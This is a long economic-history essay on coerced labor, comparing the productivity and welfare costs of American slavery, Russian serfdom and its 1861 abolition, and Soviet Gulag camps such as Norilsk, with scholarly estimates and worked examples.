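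Fogel and Engerman wrote that slaves and free farmers both worked 70 to 75 hours a week in the busiest periods, and that slaves did not work more days a year. David and Temin found no source for this in the book, and argued that the busiest periods were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Fogel and Engerman later emphasized the pace of work more. Econlib's entry on slavery quotes their claim that slaves in gangs did as much "in roughly 35 minutes as a free farmer did in a full hour," which would be about 70 percent more output per hour. If the claim is right, longer hours can't explain the plantations' lead. But gang work also took much more exertion per hour than work on a family farm, and a fair measure of labor would count that too.

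On either account, planters got more output from enslaved people by making them work more, as we would expect from Barzel's argument and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The extra work reduces total surplus but not the owner's profit.

Many economic historians accept the finding that slave farming was efficient compared with free farming but disagree about why. In a review essay on *Time on the Cross*, Weiss cites a 1995 survey in which only 28 percent of the economists and 35 percent of the historians rejected this finding, though some of the others agreed only with reservations. Weiss also quotes a leading textbook's conclusion that the measure had held up but that the sources of the difference "remain a mystery."

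### Whippings and rewards

*Time on the Cross* originally attributed much of the slaves' output to rewards. Fogel and Engerman argued that planters used force only where it was profitable, and that slaves often worked hard because they could gain by it. As evidence, they calculated that whippings averaged only 0.7 per field hand per year. The figure came from a single Louisiana plantation, whose owner, Bennet Barrow, had recorded punishments.

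Weiss reports that the historian Herbert Gutman objected that Fogel and Engerman had miscounted the whippings, greatly overstated the number of field hands and misjudged how long the record ran. Gutman thought it more relevant to ask how often Barrow used the whip at all, and found that he had somebody whipped every 4.56 days on average. The two figures are closer than they sound, because Fogel and Engerman's is a rate per person and Gutman's is a rate for the whole plantation. A whipping every 4.56 days makes 80 a year, which would be 0.7 per hand with 115 field hands and slightly more than one per hand with 70.

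Neither rate measures how much whipping influenced people's work, since everyone who saw or heard about a whipping had reason to fear the next one. Barrow himself did not think his plantation ran on rewards. His written rules compared it to a machine whose parts needed a steady "impelling force" that the master had to supply.

Other plantation records are less informative about punishment. Printed account books had pages for the cotton each person picked, but none for whippings, payments to slaves or prizes. After examining thousands of these records, Olmstead and Rhode conclude that picking contests were rare, and that owners relied mainly on terror, physical punishment and the threat of breaking up families. Hornbeck and Logan cite an 1849 account by Henry Bibb, who had escaped from slavery. Bibb described how an owner offered prizes for picking the most cotton, then used the results to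 set a minimum for each picker and punished anyone who later fell below it.

Econlib's entry summarizes a more basic objection that Fenoaltea made in 1981. If slaves produced more than free workers, rewards can't be the reason, because employers of free workers could offer rewards too. The only thing a slaveholder could do that other employers couldn't was use force.

The objection is compatible with owners also using rewards. An owner could force people into a gang that free workers would have avoided, then offer extra food or money to those who kept up. The reward would increase output, but the owner would still have needed force to get people into the gang at that price.

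### The fourfold rise in cotton picking

By most accounts, the harvest limited how much cotton a plantation could produce. Planters therefore put nearly everyone to work picking in September and October, and many weighed what each person picked each day. For *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode (2008) collected about 700,000 of these daily weights for 6,200 people on 142 plantations. Between 1801 and 1862, the average amount a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold, or 2.3 percent a year.

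Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to better plants. The main early variety of Upland cotton, the kind grown away from the coast, was hard to pick and had a low yield. Planters then used Mexican seed to breed varieties with larger bolls, the pods that hold the fiber. They cite an earlier estimate that daily picking jumped from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 when the Petit Gulf variety arrived in the late 1820s. A new seed explains such a quick jump more easily than a gradual increase in cruelty does.

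The historian Edward Baptist gives a different explanation in his 2014 book *The Half Has Never Been Told*. He argues that overseers used calibrated torture: they weighed each person's cotton, whipped those who fell short of their quota, and raised the quota once people learned to meet it. Slaves avoided the whip by finding ways to pick faster. The planter Bibb described used much the same method, so some planters almost certainly did this. The dispute is over how much of the sixty-year increase this method can explain.

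Planters grew Sea Island cotton, a separate species with long, fine fiber, along the coasts of South Carolina, Georgia and Florida. The Mexican varieties did not make it easier to pick, but its planters also owned slaves, kept records and used whips. If whipping had caused the increase elsewhere, the amount of Sea Island cotton picked should have risen too, but Olmstead and Rhode found no comparable rise.

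Baptist (2015) defended his explanation in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* against the sociologist John Clegg, who had used the economists' work to criticize it. Coastal planters generally used the task system, so their slaves may not have faced the same constantly rising demands, which weakens the Sea Island comparison. The comparison is still a problem for Baptist's explanation, because these planters could also have raised the daily tasks if whipping alone were enough to make people pick four times as much.

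Another test is to compare slaves with free workers. In *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, the anonymous economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014) puts the increase at 25 to 100 pounds a day and reports that free workers later picked about as much as slaves had in 1860. If so, people could reach the new rates without torture once they had the new plants. The blogger still allows that more intense work may account for up to a quarter of the increase. Olmstead and Rhode (2018), in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism*, also accuse Baptist of mishandling historical evidence.

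The evidence favors seeds as the main cause of the increase, but force may still have been important. Planters may have used about as much force in 1801 as in 1862, and in both years it may have kept picking above the level that free people would have chosen. When a better plant raised the amount a person could pick, the owner could demand more, so the work did not necessarily become easier for slaves.

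### What happened after emancipation

The end of slavery allows a more direct comparison, because many of the same people kept farming the same land. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in 1977 that working hours fell by 15 to 20 percent among black men and by 40 to 55 percent among black women. The total labor of former slaves fell by almost a third. Part of the decline among women is misleading, since many moved from field work to housework and child care, which output statistics leave out. Children and old people also did less field work, and some children went to school instead.

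According to Econlib, in 1880 output per person from farming, mining and manufacturing in the former Confederate states was still almost 20 percent below its prewar level. Economic historians disagree about the causes, but agree that damage from the war can't explain such a large and lasting decline. But cotton production came close to its prewar peak within five years, mainly because farmers used more land for it.

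Fogel and Engerman blamed the decline on the loss of the large plantations and their economies of scale. But a plantation's scale was useful largely because its owner could force people to work in gangs. After emancipation, planters tried to keep the gangs by paying wages, and many freed people refused. Most eventually became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot as a family and gave the landowner part of the crop. Planters and sharecroppers knew both ways of farming, and the sharecroppers could have returned to gang work if they had thought the pay was worth it.

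Fogel and Engerman cite evidence that gang workers on four Louisiana plantations earned 2.1 to 2.4 times as much as sharecroppers in 1865 and 1866. They write that, despite this premium, planters could not keep the gangs together without the right to use force.

David and Temin give several reasons to doubt this figure. Terrible weather ruined the sharecroppers' harvests in both years, so the gap in earnings was larger than anyone choosing between wage work and sharecropping would have expected. The Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency set up to help former slaves, had also set high wages in those parishes. The wages did attract people. In May 1866, only 21 percent of the black workers under the Bureau's supervision in Louisiana were sharecroppers, and the rest worked for some kind of wage. Paid gangs seem to have lasted in the sugar districts. So gang work did not always require force, but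 employers had to pay for it, and most cotton planters apparently found the price too high.

The premium may reflect more than the burden of harder work, because people who had just left slavery must have found a gang with an overseer uncomfortably close to it. One observer wrote that freed people were willing to work, but "for no one but themselves."

### The gain from ending slavery

Even *Time on the Cross* implies that slavery reduced total surplus. According to Econlib's entry, Fogel and Engerman used the gang premium to estimate what slaves lost in 1850 by working at a pace they would not have chosen. They put the loss at $84 million and the planters' gain at only about $10 million, a difference of roughly a tenth of the South's income. The economist Jeffrey Hummel later put the net loss at between $38 million and $176 million. He separately estimated that slave patrols cost at least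 $4.5 million a year in people's time. The law made most white men serve in the patrols or pay a fine, so even people without slaves helped bear this cost.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Hornbeck and Logan extend this reasoning from gang work to slavery as a whole. They estimate that, in 1860 dollars, a free Southern farm population produced about $40 a year in labor income per person, counting children, and that an enslaved one produced $60. A slave also cost the owner $60 a year, with about $30 going to food, clothing and housing and $30 to interest on the purchase price. The two figures match because owners would keep buying slaves until another one added no more to output than to costs.

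Suppose slavery costs the enslaved person the equivalent of $100 a year. Freeing this person lowers output by $20, from $60 to $40, but it also lowers the cost of the labor by $60, from $100 to the free wage of $40, so the net gain is $40. In general, the gain from freeing one person is the cost of slavery to that person minus the employer's cost of $60. Hornbeck and Logan multiply this gain by the 4 million people enslaved in 1860 and compare the result with total U.S. output.

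| How they value the cost of slavery | Yearly cost per person | Gain per person freed | Total gain as share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for gang work | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| Gang premium plus the rest of the person's time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 times yearly income | $280 | $220 | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 times yearly income | $420 | $360 | 35% |
| Value of life at 200 times yearly income | $560 | $500 | 48% |

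Their main range is from 4 percent (first row) to 35 percent (fourth row). At the rate technology was then improving, productivity would have taken 7 to 60 years to rise that much. Output fell, so output statistics would not have shown the gain, which consists of people no longer having to bear exhaustion, fear and separation.

The lowest estimate of the yearly cost is 2.5 times the income of a free farm worker, so it depends on the same doubtful Louisiana wages. It counts only the gang work and leaves out whippings, sexual abuse, the sale of relatives and the loss of control over the hours outside work.

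The 35 percent figure depends on a much bolder assumption, that enslavement is in effect as great a loss as death. Economists infer the "value of a statistical life" from the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. If someone needs 150 percent more pay to accept an additional 1 percent chance of dying each year, the implied value is 150 times yearly income, or $6,000 for a person with $40 a year. Hornbeck and Logan take 7 percent interest on this sum, $420, as the yearly cost of being enslaved.

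This is the weakest step in the calculation, because the money people want in return for a small risk of dying is a poor guide to how bad they would find years of slavery. Hornbeck and Logan point out that former slaves often spoke of preferring death to a return to slavery, and that some risked their lives to escape. They also say that their method doesn't assume that most people would have preferred to die. But if life in slavery was better than death for most people, $420 is too high for them, unless it makes up for harms that the method omits, such as those to their descendants.

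The employer's cost is also uncertain, which matters most for the lowest estimate. Interest of $30 a year at 7 percent implies a purchase price of about $430, but the average slave sold for about $750 in 1860. Using the $750 price raises the employer's cost to about $82 a year and lowers the lowest estimate from 4 percent of US output to less than 2 percent. Hornbeck and Logan use the lower price because buyers in 1860 were also paying for an expected rise in the value of slaves.

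We can be more confident that emancipation produced a gain than about its size. On their figure for the employer's cost, emancipation raised total surplus if slavery cost each enslaved person more than $60 a year, or one and a half times what a free farm worker earned per family member. The Louisiana wages suggest that gang work alone may have cost that much. Those wages went to free workers, who could leave the gang at night and whose families could not be sold, so they don't reflect the other harms of slavery.

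## Farm output after serfdom ended in Russia and Eastern Europe

Farm output in Russia rose after Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, whereas output in the American South fell when slavery ended. Before emancipation, a Russian serf usually farmed a plot that fed his own family and also owed his landlord labor or payments. He could therefore decide how to spend much of his time, which field hands on a cotton plantation could rarely do.

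Just before abolition, about 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia were serfs belonging to private landlords. Another 40 percent were state peasants, who lived on government land, owed fixed dues and were formally free. Landlords could buy, sell and lease serfs, and had almost complete discretion over what the serfs owed them. Domar attributed serfdom to a shortage of labor, but Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, in *New Russian Economic History*, cite a study of seventeenth-century districts that found no link between the amount of land per worker and the share of serfs.

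### Labor days and rent

Some serfs owed *barshchina*, or labor dues, and worked a certain number of days on the lord's land. Others owed *obrok*, a rent in money or goods, and used their time as they liked. Many estates combined the two.

Suppose a serf works six days a week and owes three of them to his lord. A day of easy work adds 10 pounds of grain to the harvest and a day of hard work adds 16, but the extra effort is as unpleasant to him as losing 4 pounds. He works hard on his own strip, because he keeps the extra 6 pounds, but does easy work on the lord's strip, where he would gain nothing from the extra effort.

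If he owed a fixed rent instead, he would keep everything extra he grew on all six days. The table gives the results in pounds of grain a week.

| Terms | Harvest | Lord receives | Peasant keeps | Burden of hard work | Peasant's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labor days | 78 | 30 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| Rent fixed at 33 | 96 | 33 | 63 | 24 | 39 |
| Rent that the lord may raise | 60 | 33 | 27 | 0 | 27 |

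A fixed rent of 33 pounds leaves both lord and peasant better off than labor dues do. But suppose the lord sees the harvest of 96 pounds and raises the rent to 60. By working hard, the peasant would gain 12 pounds a week in the first year (39 instead of 27) and lose 15 pounds a week in every later year (12 instead of 27). He is therefore better off appearing able to grow only 60 pounds. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Slaves hid how much they could do for the same reason when owners kept raising the quota. The effect can also undermine labor dues, since a lord who sees a good crop on the serf's own strip can demand a fourth day of work.

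A lord could also pay a steward to make serfs work hard on his land. In the example, this would bring in up to 18 more pounds a week from each serf. Stanziani, in *Labor and Dependence on Russian Estates*, cites the historian Steven Hoch's finding that supervision could be cheap because owners relied on the authority that heads of households already had over their families. In the early nineteenth century, many estates started to set labor dues by the task instead of the day, much as rice planters did in South Carolina.

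Labor dues were more common in the fertile Black Earth region, while rents were more common near industrial areas. Rising prices also made labor dues more attractive to lords. Agricultural prices rose two and a half times during the eighteenth century, which benefited lords who used labor dues to grow their own grain but not those who collected a fixed money rent.

### What happened after 1861

*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya 2018) compares 46 provinces of European Russia before and after abolition. The share of serfs in the rural population ranged from almost zero in Arkhangelsk to 83 percent in Mogilev. If abolition raised output, output after 1861 should have risen further above its earlier trend in provinces where that share had been larger.

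Provinces with many serfs might have improved around 1861 for reasons other than emancipation. Markevich and Zhuravskaya address this in their 2017 working paper of the same title by using the history of monastery land. In 1764, Catherine the Great confiscated the lands of the Orthodox Church, along with the serfs on them. The crown was reluctant to give these lands to nobles, so a century later there were fewer private serfs in provinces where monasteries had once owned many. Monasteries had acquired most of their land before serfdom existed, so its location should be unrelated to economic changes in the 1860s. When Markevich and Zhuravskaya use only the differences in serfdom that monastery land predicts, they still find a gain. They also find no sign that provinces with more serfs were already pulling ahead before 1861.

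According to the survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues, abolishing serfdom raised grain yields by 15.3 percent in the average province, where 45 percent of rural people had been serfs. Yields had been growing by about 4 percent a decade, so the gain equaled nearly forty years of growth at that rate. If the whole gain came from land that serfs had worked, yields there rose by about a third.

*This land is my land* (2018), a summary by the article's publisher, the American Economic Association, gives the other main estimates. Industrial output rose by 37 percent and total output by 17.7 percent. Men from former serf families born after emancipation were 0.78 centimeters taller than they would have been under serfdom.

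"Yield" here means grain harvested per grain sown, because nobody collected comparable figures on labor before and after 1861. Longer working hours could also raise yields, but the 2017 paper cites other historians' estimates that the average peasant household worked fewer days after abolition and that a given area of land needed about as much working time as before. If these estimates are right, output per day also rose, so the Russian gain did not come from the kind of extra exertion that planters forced from American slaves.

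The height estimate comes from army records of conscripts measured at 21. Height depends heavily on nutrition in the womb and the first three years of life, so an improvement in diet shows up in the first children born after it. The estimated gain was 1.35 centimeters in the 2017 paper but 0.78 in the published article, which shows how sensitive it is to the method. Under the paper's formula for converting height into income, 0.78 centimeters corresponds to an income gain of about a fifth. Some of the gain may have come from landlords taking less rather than from larger harvests.

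### Why yields rose so quickly

Three-quarters of the gain in yields came within ten years, according to the AEA. Schooling and better machinery would have taken longer to raise yields this much, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya find no increase in the area under cultivation. But landlords immediately lost the power to raise dues, because the law of 1861 fixed them. Within two years, written charters had replaced the remaining labor days with a set rent.

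Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested whether the ratchet effect had held yields down by comparing provinces where landlords had kept dues steady under serfdom with those where they had not. No direct record of this exists, so they used the share of serfs who voluntarily accepted their charter, reasoning that serfs would agree most readily where the charter only wrote down existing terms. Yields rose clearly in the 25 provinces where fewer than about half the serfs had agreed. In the others, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern fits the ratchet effect, though peasants may also have signed because they were offered good terms or had little choice.

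Freed serfs also chose their crops more carefully. Peasants had to decide how much grain to sow in the fall and how much in the spring. After 1861, their choices in former serf provinces followed temperatures and world prices more closely than before. A landlord could hardly have ordered this from a distance, because it required local knowledge and concern for the result. Part of the gain therefore came from what Fenoaltea calls care.

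### Land that belonged to the commune

Emancipation gave serfs their personal freedom at once, but they bought their land from the landlords between 1862 and 1882, mostly with government loans that they had 49 years to repay. The title went to the village commune instead of to each household. About 80 percent of communes in the European provinces were repartition communes, which could move strips of land from one household to another. In the rest, families inherited their strips.

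Suppose manuring a strip of land costs a household 10 rubles and adds 3 rubles to the value of each of the next five harvests. A household that keeps the strip for all five harvests gains 5 rubles. If the commune reassigns the strip after two harvests, the household loses 4 rubles, so a household that expects this has no financial reason to manure the strip.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya separate the effect of the land reform from that of personal freedom by using differences in when villages bought their land. Landlords in debt had reason to delay the sale, because the government deducted their debts to it from the price, and the rent they gave up was usually higher than the interest on their loans. In their 2017 paper, they use debt to predict the timing of sales and estimate that freedom alone raised yields in the average province by 35 percent, and that the land reform then lowered them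 by 15 percent.

The second number, the effect of the land reform, is much less certain. In a simpler comparison that does not use landlords' debts, the effect is still negative but too small to distinguish from zero. The debt method also assumes that indebted provinces did not differ in other ways that affected harvests. Markevich and Zhuravskaya defend this assumption by citing evidence that nobles borrowed mainly to keep up appearances and that banks lent for political reasons. The loss occurred only in provinces with repartition communes, as the manure example would predict.

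Zhuravskaya and colleagues report some evidence that the commune mattered less. Between 1892 and 1913, yields on communal land stayed lower than on private land but grew about as fast. Another study, of villages near Moscow, concluded that households got around many of the commune's restrictions.

A 1906 reform that let peasants take their land out of the commune raised productivity by about 10 percent in an average province and year, but private ownership alone was not enough. Yields rose where whole villages consolidated each family's scattered strips into a single farm, and at first fell where peasants received titles to their old strips. A family whose strips lay among its neighbors' still had to plow and harvest at the same time as they did.

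### Estates that did well under serfdom

Some historians argue that serf estates were more dynamic than these results imply. Tracy Dennison studied Voshchazhnikovo, a large estate of the noble Sheremetev family, whose serfs traded extensively. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues' account of her findings, the Sheremetevs set up rules that bound the family to stable terms, which raised both its income and the serfs' welfare.

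Stanziani argues that landlords returned to labor dues in the late eighteenth century while their estates were becoming more commercial. Noble estates hosted 36 percent of Russia's rural fairs in 1760 and 51 percent in 1800. Some serfs ran businesses and hired workers. Landlords competed for skilled weavers and advanced them money or raw materials to keep them, which suggests that the law alone did not hold people in place.

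This is good evidence that serfdom did not prevent all growth. But an economy can grow and still produce less than it would if people were free, and only a comparison with free or state peasants can show the difference. The Sheremetev estate supports Markevich and Zhuravskaya's explanation, since it did well by giving up the power to raise dues at will. Few landlords could convincingly promise to give up that power, because no law stopped them from breaking the promise.

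Serfdom could also be profitable while holding down output. In *The Slow Road from Serfdom*, Buggle and Nafziger (2018) cite an article by Domar and Mark Machina, who compared the prices of land with and without resident serfs and concluded that serfdom was profitable for the nobility up to 1861. In *Empires of Labor* (2025), Stanziani also argues that coercion was profitable and that governments ended it for political reasons, but he describes diminishing returns from serfdom before 1861 and says that abolition revitalized the economy.

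### The Baltic provinces and Prussia

The Baltic provinces freed their serfs between 1816 and 1819 but gave them no land, so researchers can use them to study the effect of freedom without communal ownership. Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that emancipation raised yields there about as much as in the rest of the empire, but with only three provinces, the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

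Landlords in eastern Prussia had police and judicial powers over their serfs, who had to work on the estates and needed permission to marry (Deutschlandmuseum, *Reform, Prussian-style*). The government began to free them with an edict in October 1807. *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labour Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2025) uses county data to argue that industry gave some landlords a reason to cooperate. Those who owned water mills and other equipment needed careful workers, and punishment was a poor way to get them. The argument is close to Fenoaltea's, but it concerns why landlords freed their serfs and does not measure how much output changed afterward.

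### Towns, factories and the freedom to move

Access to markets probably contributed more to the early gain in grain yields than people leaving for better jobs. According to the 2017 paper, yields rose more near Moscow, where peasants could sell a surplus more easily. Moves to better jobs can't account for most of the gain, because many serfs had already been working away from home. In the 1840s, according to Stanziani, between a quarter and a third of males in the north-west and west had travel permits. After 1861 the commune still controlled passports, and it had reason to keep its members from leaving because they were jointly responsible for taxes.

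Workers' movement mattered more for industry, but the size of the industrial gain is uncertain. In the 2017 paper, industrial output in the average province rose by 39 percent in the simple comparison and more than tripled in the comparison based on monastery land. Markevich and Zhuravskaya suggest that the larger figure applies to places where nobles had most wanted land and abolition therefore released the most labor. In some versions, the estimate is no longer statistically significant once they account for spending by the new local councils.

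Later changes in the law give a better idea of how much harm the restrictions on movement did. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that the ability to sell communal land after 1906 explains about 18 percent of the migration from European Russia to the empire's less populated Asian part.

Serfdom affected towns for much longer than it affected incentives in the fields. Buggle and Nafziger matched the share of serfs in each district in 1858 to recent household surveys. Where the share was 25 percentage points higher, households today spend 9 to 17 percent less. Cities in such districts were 25 to 38 percent smaller throughout the twentieth century. Buggle and Nafziger think that serfdom delayed the growth of towns and industry, and that Soviet planners then put new investment where industry already existed. They find little sign that former serf districts differ in trust, political attitudes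 or public services.

Districts where serfs owed labor are more agricultural today than those where they paid rent, and households there own fewer phones, cars and computers. This fits the idea that rent let people learn trades and move into other work. But landlords tended to choose rent where the soil was poor and other jobs were available, so the rent districts might have industrialized sooner anyway.

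A correlation across 150 years could have many other causes. Buggle and Nafziger calculate that unmeasured differences between districts could explain away their main estimates only if they mattered more than the measured ones. When they also account for population density or religion in the nineteenth century, weaker unmeasured differences would be enough. They dropped an earlier test based on monasteries because monasteries may have stood in places that differed in lasting ways. Lasting differences between places are less of a problem for Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who compare each province with its own past.

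The lasting gap in towns and industry also affects estimates of what Russia lost by waiting until 1861 to free its serfs. The 2017 paper calculates that Russia would have been about 50 percent richer in 1913 if it had freed them in 1820. Most of this gain comes from assuming that growth would have been faster from 1820 onward. If abolition had produced only a single jump in output, the gain would have been 18 percent.

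## Soviet camps and Nazi forced labor

In 1929, 68 years after serfdom ended, the Soviet leadership decided to use convicts to open up remote parts of the country. The interior ministry's Gulag, short for "Main Administration of Camps," came to run the system. It held 1.9 million prisoners at the start of 1941 and 2.5 million in the early 1950s. Its accounts stayed secret until the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of the first archival studies appeared in *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev.

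According to Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, Soviet officials hoped to use prisoners in the Arctic, where free workers would go only for very high pay. The state could send prisoners there by decree and move them again when a project ended. Officials also expected close supervision to make prisoners as productive as free workers. Prisoners made up only about 2 percent of the labor force, but nearly one in five construction workers was a prisoner, and prisoners mined almost all the country's gold and diamonds.

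The Gulag did not choose how many prisoners it got, and Ertz (2003), in *Trading Effort for Freedom*, finds strong evidence that it never tried to influence the number of arrests. The state also put politics before its need for labor. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, reports that it executed almost 700,000 people between August 1937 and November 1938, many of them able-bodied men with skills that the camps badly needed. Unlike a slaveholder, a camp director had paid nothing for his prisoners, and the courts sent him more.

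Comparisons with free workers are difficult because Soviet workers outside the camps weren't entirely free either. A law of June 1940 made it a crime to quit a job without permission or to arrive more than 20 minutes late. Sokolov, in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, counts almost 1.8 million convictions for absence or lateness that year. In iron and steel, the share of workers leaving their jobs each month fell from 6.6 percent just before the law to 1.9 percent at the end of the year.

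### Norilsk

Norilsk, a nickel-mining complex north of the Arctic Circle, was one of the highest-priority camps. About a third of a million prisoners passed through it between 1935 and 1953, according to Ertz's *Building Norilsk*. Its managers had good reason to keep prisoners alive, since they had to meet production targets and replacements came from far away. Doctors examined prisoners before the journey and held back those too weak for the Arctic. *Coercion versus Motivation*, by Borodkin and Ertz, reports that about 25 percent of all Gulag prisoners died each year in 1942 and 1943, compared with 5.5 percent at Norilsk, and that food and living conditions at Norilsk were somewhat better than elsewhere.

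The managers got more work mainly by taking away rest. The 1942 plan called for 317 working days per prisoner, but the actual number was 349. Prisoners remembered shifts of ten to twelve hours. A local rule banned outdoor work in extreme cold and wind, and conditions were that bad on at least 33 days a year. But in 1947 the average worker lost only two days to weather. Some of the gap arises because the average includes indoor workers.

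Norilsk also employed free workers, and had to pay them well. In the late 1940s, those who came on a three-year contract got double pay, further increments and a six-month paid vacation. Former prisoners got none of these benefits, and many could not leave town. In 1950 the director reported 25,000 free workers, including 15,000 former convicts and 5,000 exiles or people the state had forcibly resettled. Only a fifth were therefore free in the ordinary sense. The restrictions on former prisoners kept labor costs down even after their sentences ended.

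### Food as payment

Soviet camps used the same output norms as civilian industry. Prisoners who fell short got less food, and those who exceeded the norm got more. For people close to starvation, this was a powerful incentive, and it cost the camp almost nothing. In 1937, when cash bonuses at Norilsk exceeded the budget, the managers cut 400 grams of bread from the basic ration and gave it back as "bonus bread" in place of money, so prisoners who did only ordinary work got less to eat than before.

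Food motivated prisoners, but they also needed it to be able to work. A prisoner who missed the norm because he was weak got less to eat, became weaker, and missed it by more the next week. Managers at Norilsk had to cut rations cautiously because cuts often led to dysentery or tuberculosis. Rations often depended on the output of a whole work brigade, so one weak man could reduce everyone's food. This gave the others a reason to help him or to drive him harder.

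Prisoners and free workers at Norilsk had the same norms, so the share of each group that greatly exceeded them gives a rough comparison of output. In 1943, about 18 percent of prisoners and 32 percent of free workers were "Stakhanovites," the Soviet title for record-breaking workers. But prisoners had the heaviest construction jobs and poorer food, so we can't attribute the whole difference to coercion.

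### Days off the sentence

From the early 1930s, prisoners could also shorten their sentences through workday credits. Under the scale the ministry introduced in 1948, a prisoner who just met the norm earned half a day's credit for each day worked. One who reached 121 percent of the norm earned a full day and could serve only half his sentence. At 151 percent, he earned two days and could serve only a third.

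Officials called credits their best incentive, but Ertz calculated that they lowered total output in the long run. Suppose a camp receives 100 prisoners a year, each with a ten-year sentence, and nobody dies or escapes, so it holds 1,000 people. Each produces 100 units a year and costs 107 to keep and guard, a figure based on the Gulag's plan for 1940, in which expenses were about 7 percent above revenue. Now suppose every prisoner raises his output to 121 and earns one day of credit for each day served.

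| | Before credits | Just after | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Output | 100,000 | 121,000 | 60,500 |
| Cost | 107,000 | 107,000 | 53,500 |
| **Private profit** | **−7,000** | **14,000** | **7,000** |

Output rises at first because prisoners work harder and few have been released yet. Within two years the early releases outweigh the extra effort, and output eventually settles about 40 percent below its original level. The camp still goes from a loss to a profit, because each prisoner costs the same to keep but produces more. Released prisoners can also work elsewhere, but the camp's accounts don't include that work.

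An official who cared only about output would favor such a scheme only if he discounted the future by more than 50 percent a year. Some camp directors may have come close to this, since they rarely kept their posts for more than two or three years. But Ertz finds that the main pressure for credits came from the central administration, and infers from what officials did that it wanted to reduce losses. Officials may also have liked credits because they could report output per worker with pride, without working out how many prisoners they would lose.

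In 1939 the conflict between early release and the need for labor became open. The Gulag needed 1.47 million prisoners for the second quarter and expected to be at least 130,000 short. Lavrenty Beria, the new head of the interior ministry, complained that the best prisoners were leaving after serving half or a third of their sentences. He had the credits abolished, including those already earned, so the state kept the prisoners' extra work without granting the early release it had promised. He instead offered good workers better food and housing and threatened the rest with harsher punishment, up to execution.

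After the war, officials complained that the remaining incentives were far too weak. In 1948 the government brought credits back at Dalstroi, the gold-mining organization in the Far East, and then at other important projects. At some sites, the share of prisoners who exceeded 125 percent of the norm reportedly doubled, to more than half. Camps with credits held 27 percent of all prisoners at the start of 1950 and 54 percent four years later.

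Norilsk introduced credits in May 1950. Within three weeks its director, V. S. Zverev, argued that prisoners could meet the required levels in the Arctic only through superhuman effort. He lowered the level needed for the largest credit from 151 percent to between 121 and 136 percent, depending on the work, and applied the new scale before it had legal force. Zverev could expect the ministry to send replacements, so he had less reason than most to worry about early releases. But according to a 1953 report, Norilsk's most qualified prisoners had left during the previous two years, and 80 percent of the new arrivals had no qualifications.

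### Wages for prisoners

Before 1950 the Soviet camps paid small cash bonuses, which at Norilsk averaged about two rubles a day. Managers there spent less on bonuses than the plan allowed, because superiors praised low costs and bonuses were easy to cut. According to one former prisoner, managers kept the money for themselves until 1945.

The end of food rationing in the Soviet Union weakened the incentives further. In January 1948 the head of one construction enterprise wrote that his prisoners no longer got extra hot dishes for exceeding the norm, that nothing had replaced them, and that output per worker was falling. In *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG*, Borodkin and Ertz use this letter and others to trace the campaign for wages. Sergei Kruglov, the interior minister, argued that paid prisoners would produce more and would buy food, so more of them would be fit to work.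 The government introduced wages at Dalstroi first and extended them to most camps in 1950.

After the camp deducted the cost of food and clothing, prisoners at Norilsk received about 225 rubles a month in cash in 1952, roughly 15 percent of what civilians earned in comparable jobs. Pay varied widely, with about 5,000 prisoners getting more than 500 rubles and more than 8,000 getting less than 75. Inspectors that year called pay a major incentive for most prisoners.

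However, the ministry had ordered camps to pay wages without giving them extra money. Camps cut spending on food and clothing to pay the wages, but the savings were not enough. The reforms also did not solve the productivity problem across the system. In 1951 and 1952, 26 to 28 percent of the prisoners on piecework failed to meet their targets, and Khlevnyuk reports that output per worker was falling.

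### Padded reports

All these incentives depended on somebody measuring the work. Prisoners called output that existed only on paper *tufta*. A brigade might report more timber than it had cut, because a full ration depended on the figure. The brigade's superiors had little reason to object, since their own bonuses and careers depended on the same numbers. The government also funded many camp projects according to what they had spent, without designs or cost estimates, so there was often nothing to check the reports against. Norilsk's own records from the 1930s include cases in which someone had "artificially inflated" the amount of work done.

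Welsh, in the journal *Labor History*, regards tufta as resistance to the camps' auditing methods rather than mere cheating. It was also a way to survive. Whatever the motive, tufta makes the evidence on incentives less reliable. When credits doubled the number of prisoners who reached 125 percent, some surely worked harder, but everyone also had more to gain from a false report.

Even honestly reported work could be worthless. About 140,000 prisoners built the White Sea Canal in two years, and in 1950 it carried only 20 percent of the traffic it could handle. Prisoners also built part of a railroad across the Arctic, which the government never finished after spending 3.3 billion rubles on it. Khlevnyuk argues that the supply of prisoners encouraged such projects, because leaders could start them without serious calculations and move the workers elsewhere if they failed. Output statistics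 include the spending on a useless canal as investment, so they exaggerate what the camps contributed.

### Did the camps pay for themselves?

From 1929, the government wanted the camps to cover their own costs. Ertz concludes that the system as a whole never covered its full costs, although some camps may have made money. Officials disagreed about whether the camps had succeeded. A deputy head of the interior ministry declared in 1938 that they had, and another wrote ten years later that the Gulag had needed no subsidy until 1946, but the 1940 budget included a planned subsidy. In 1952, the camps directly under the Gulag expected to earn about 5.1 billion rubles and still needed a subsidy of 507 million.

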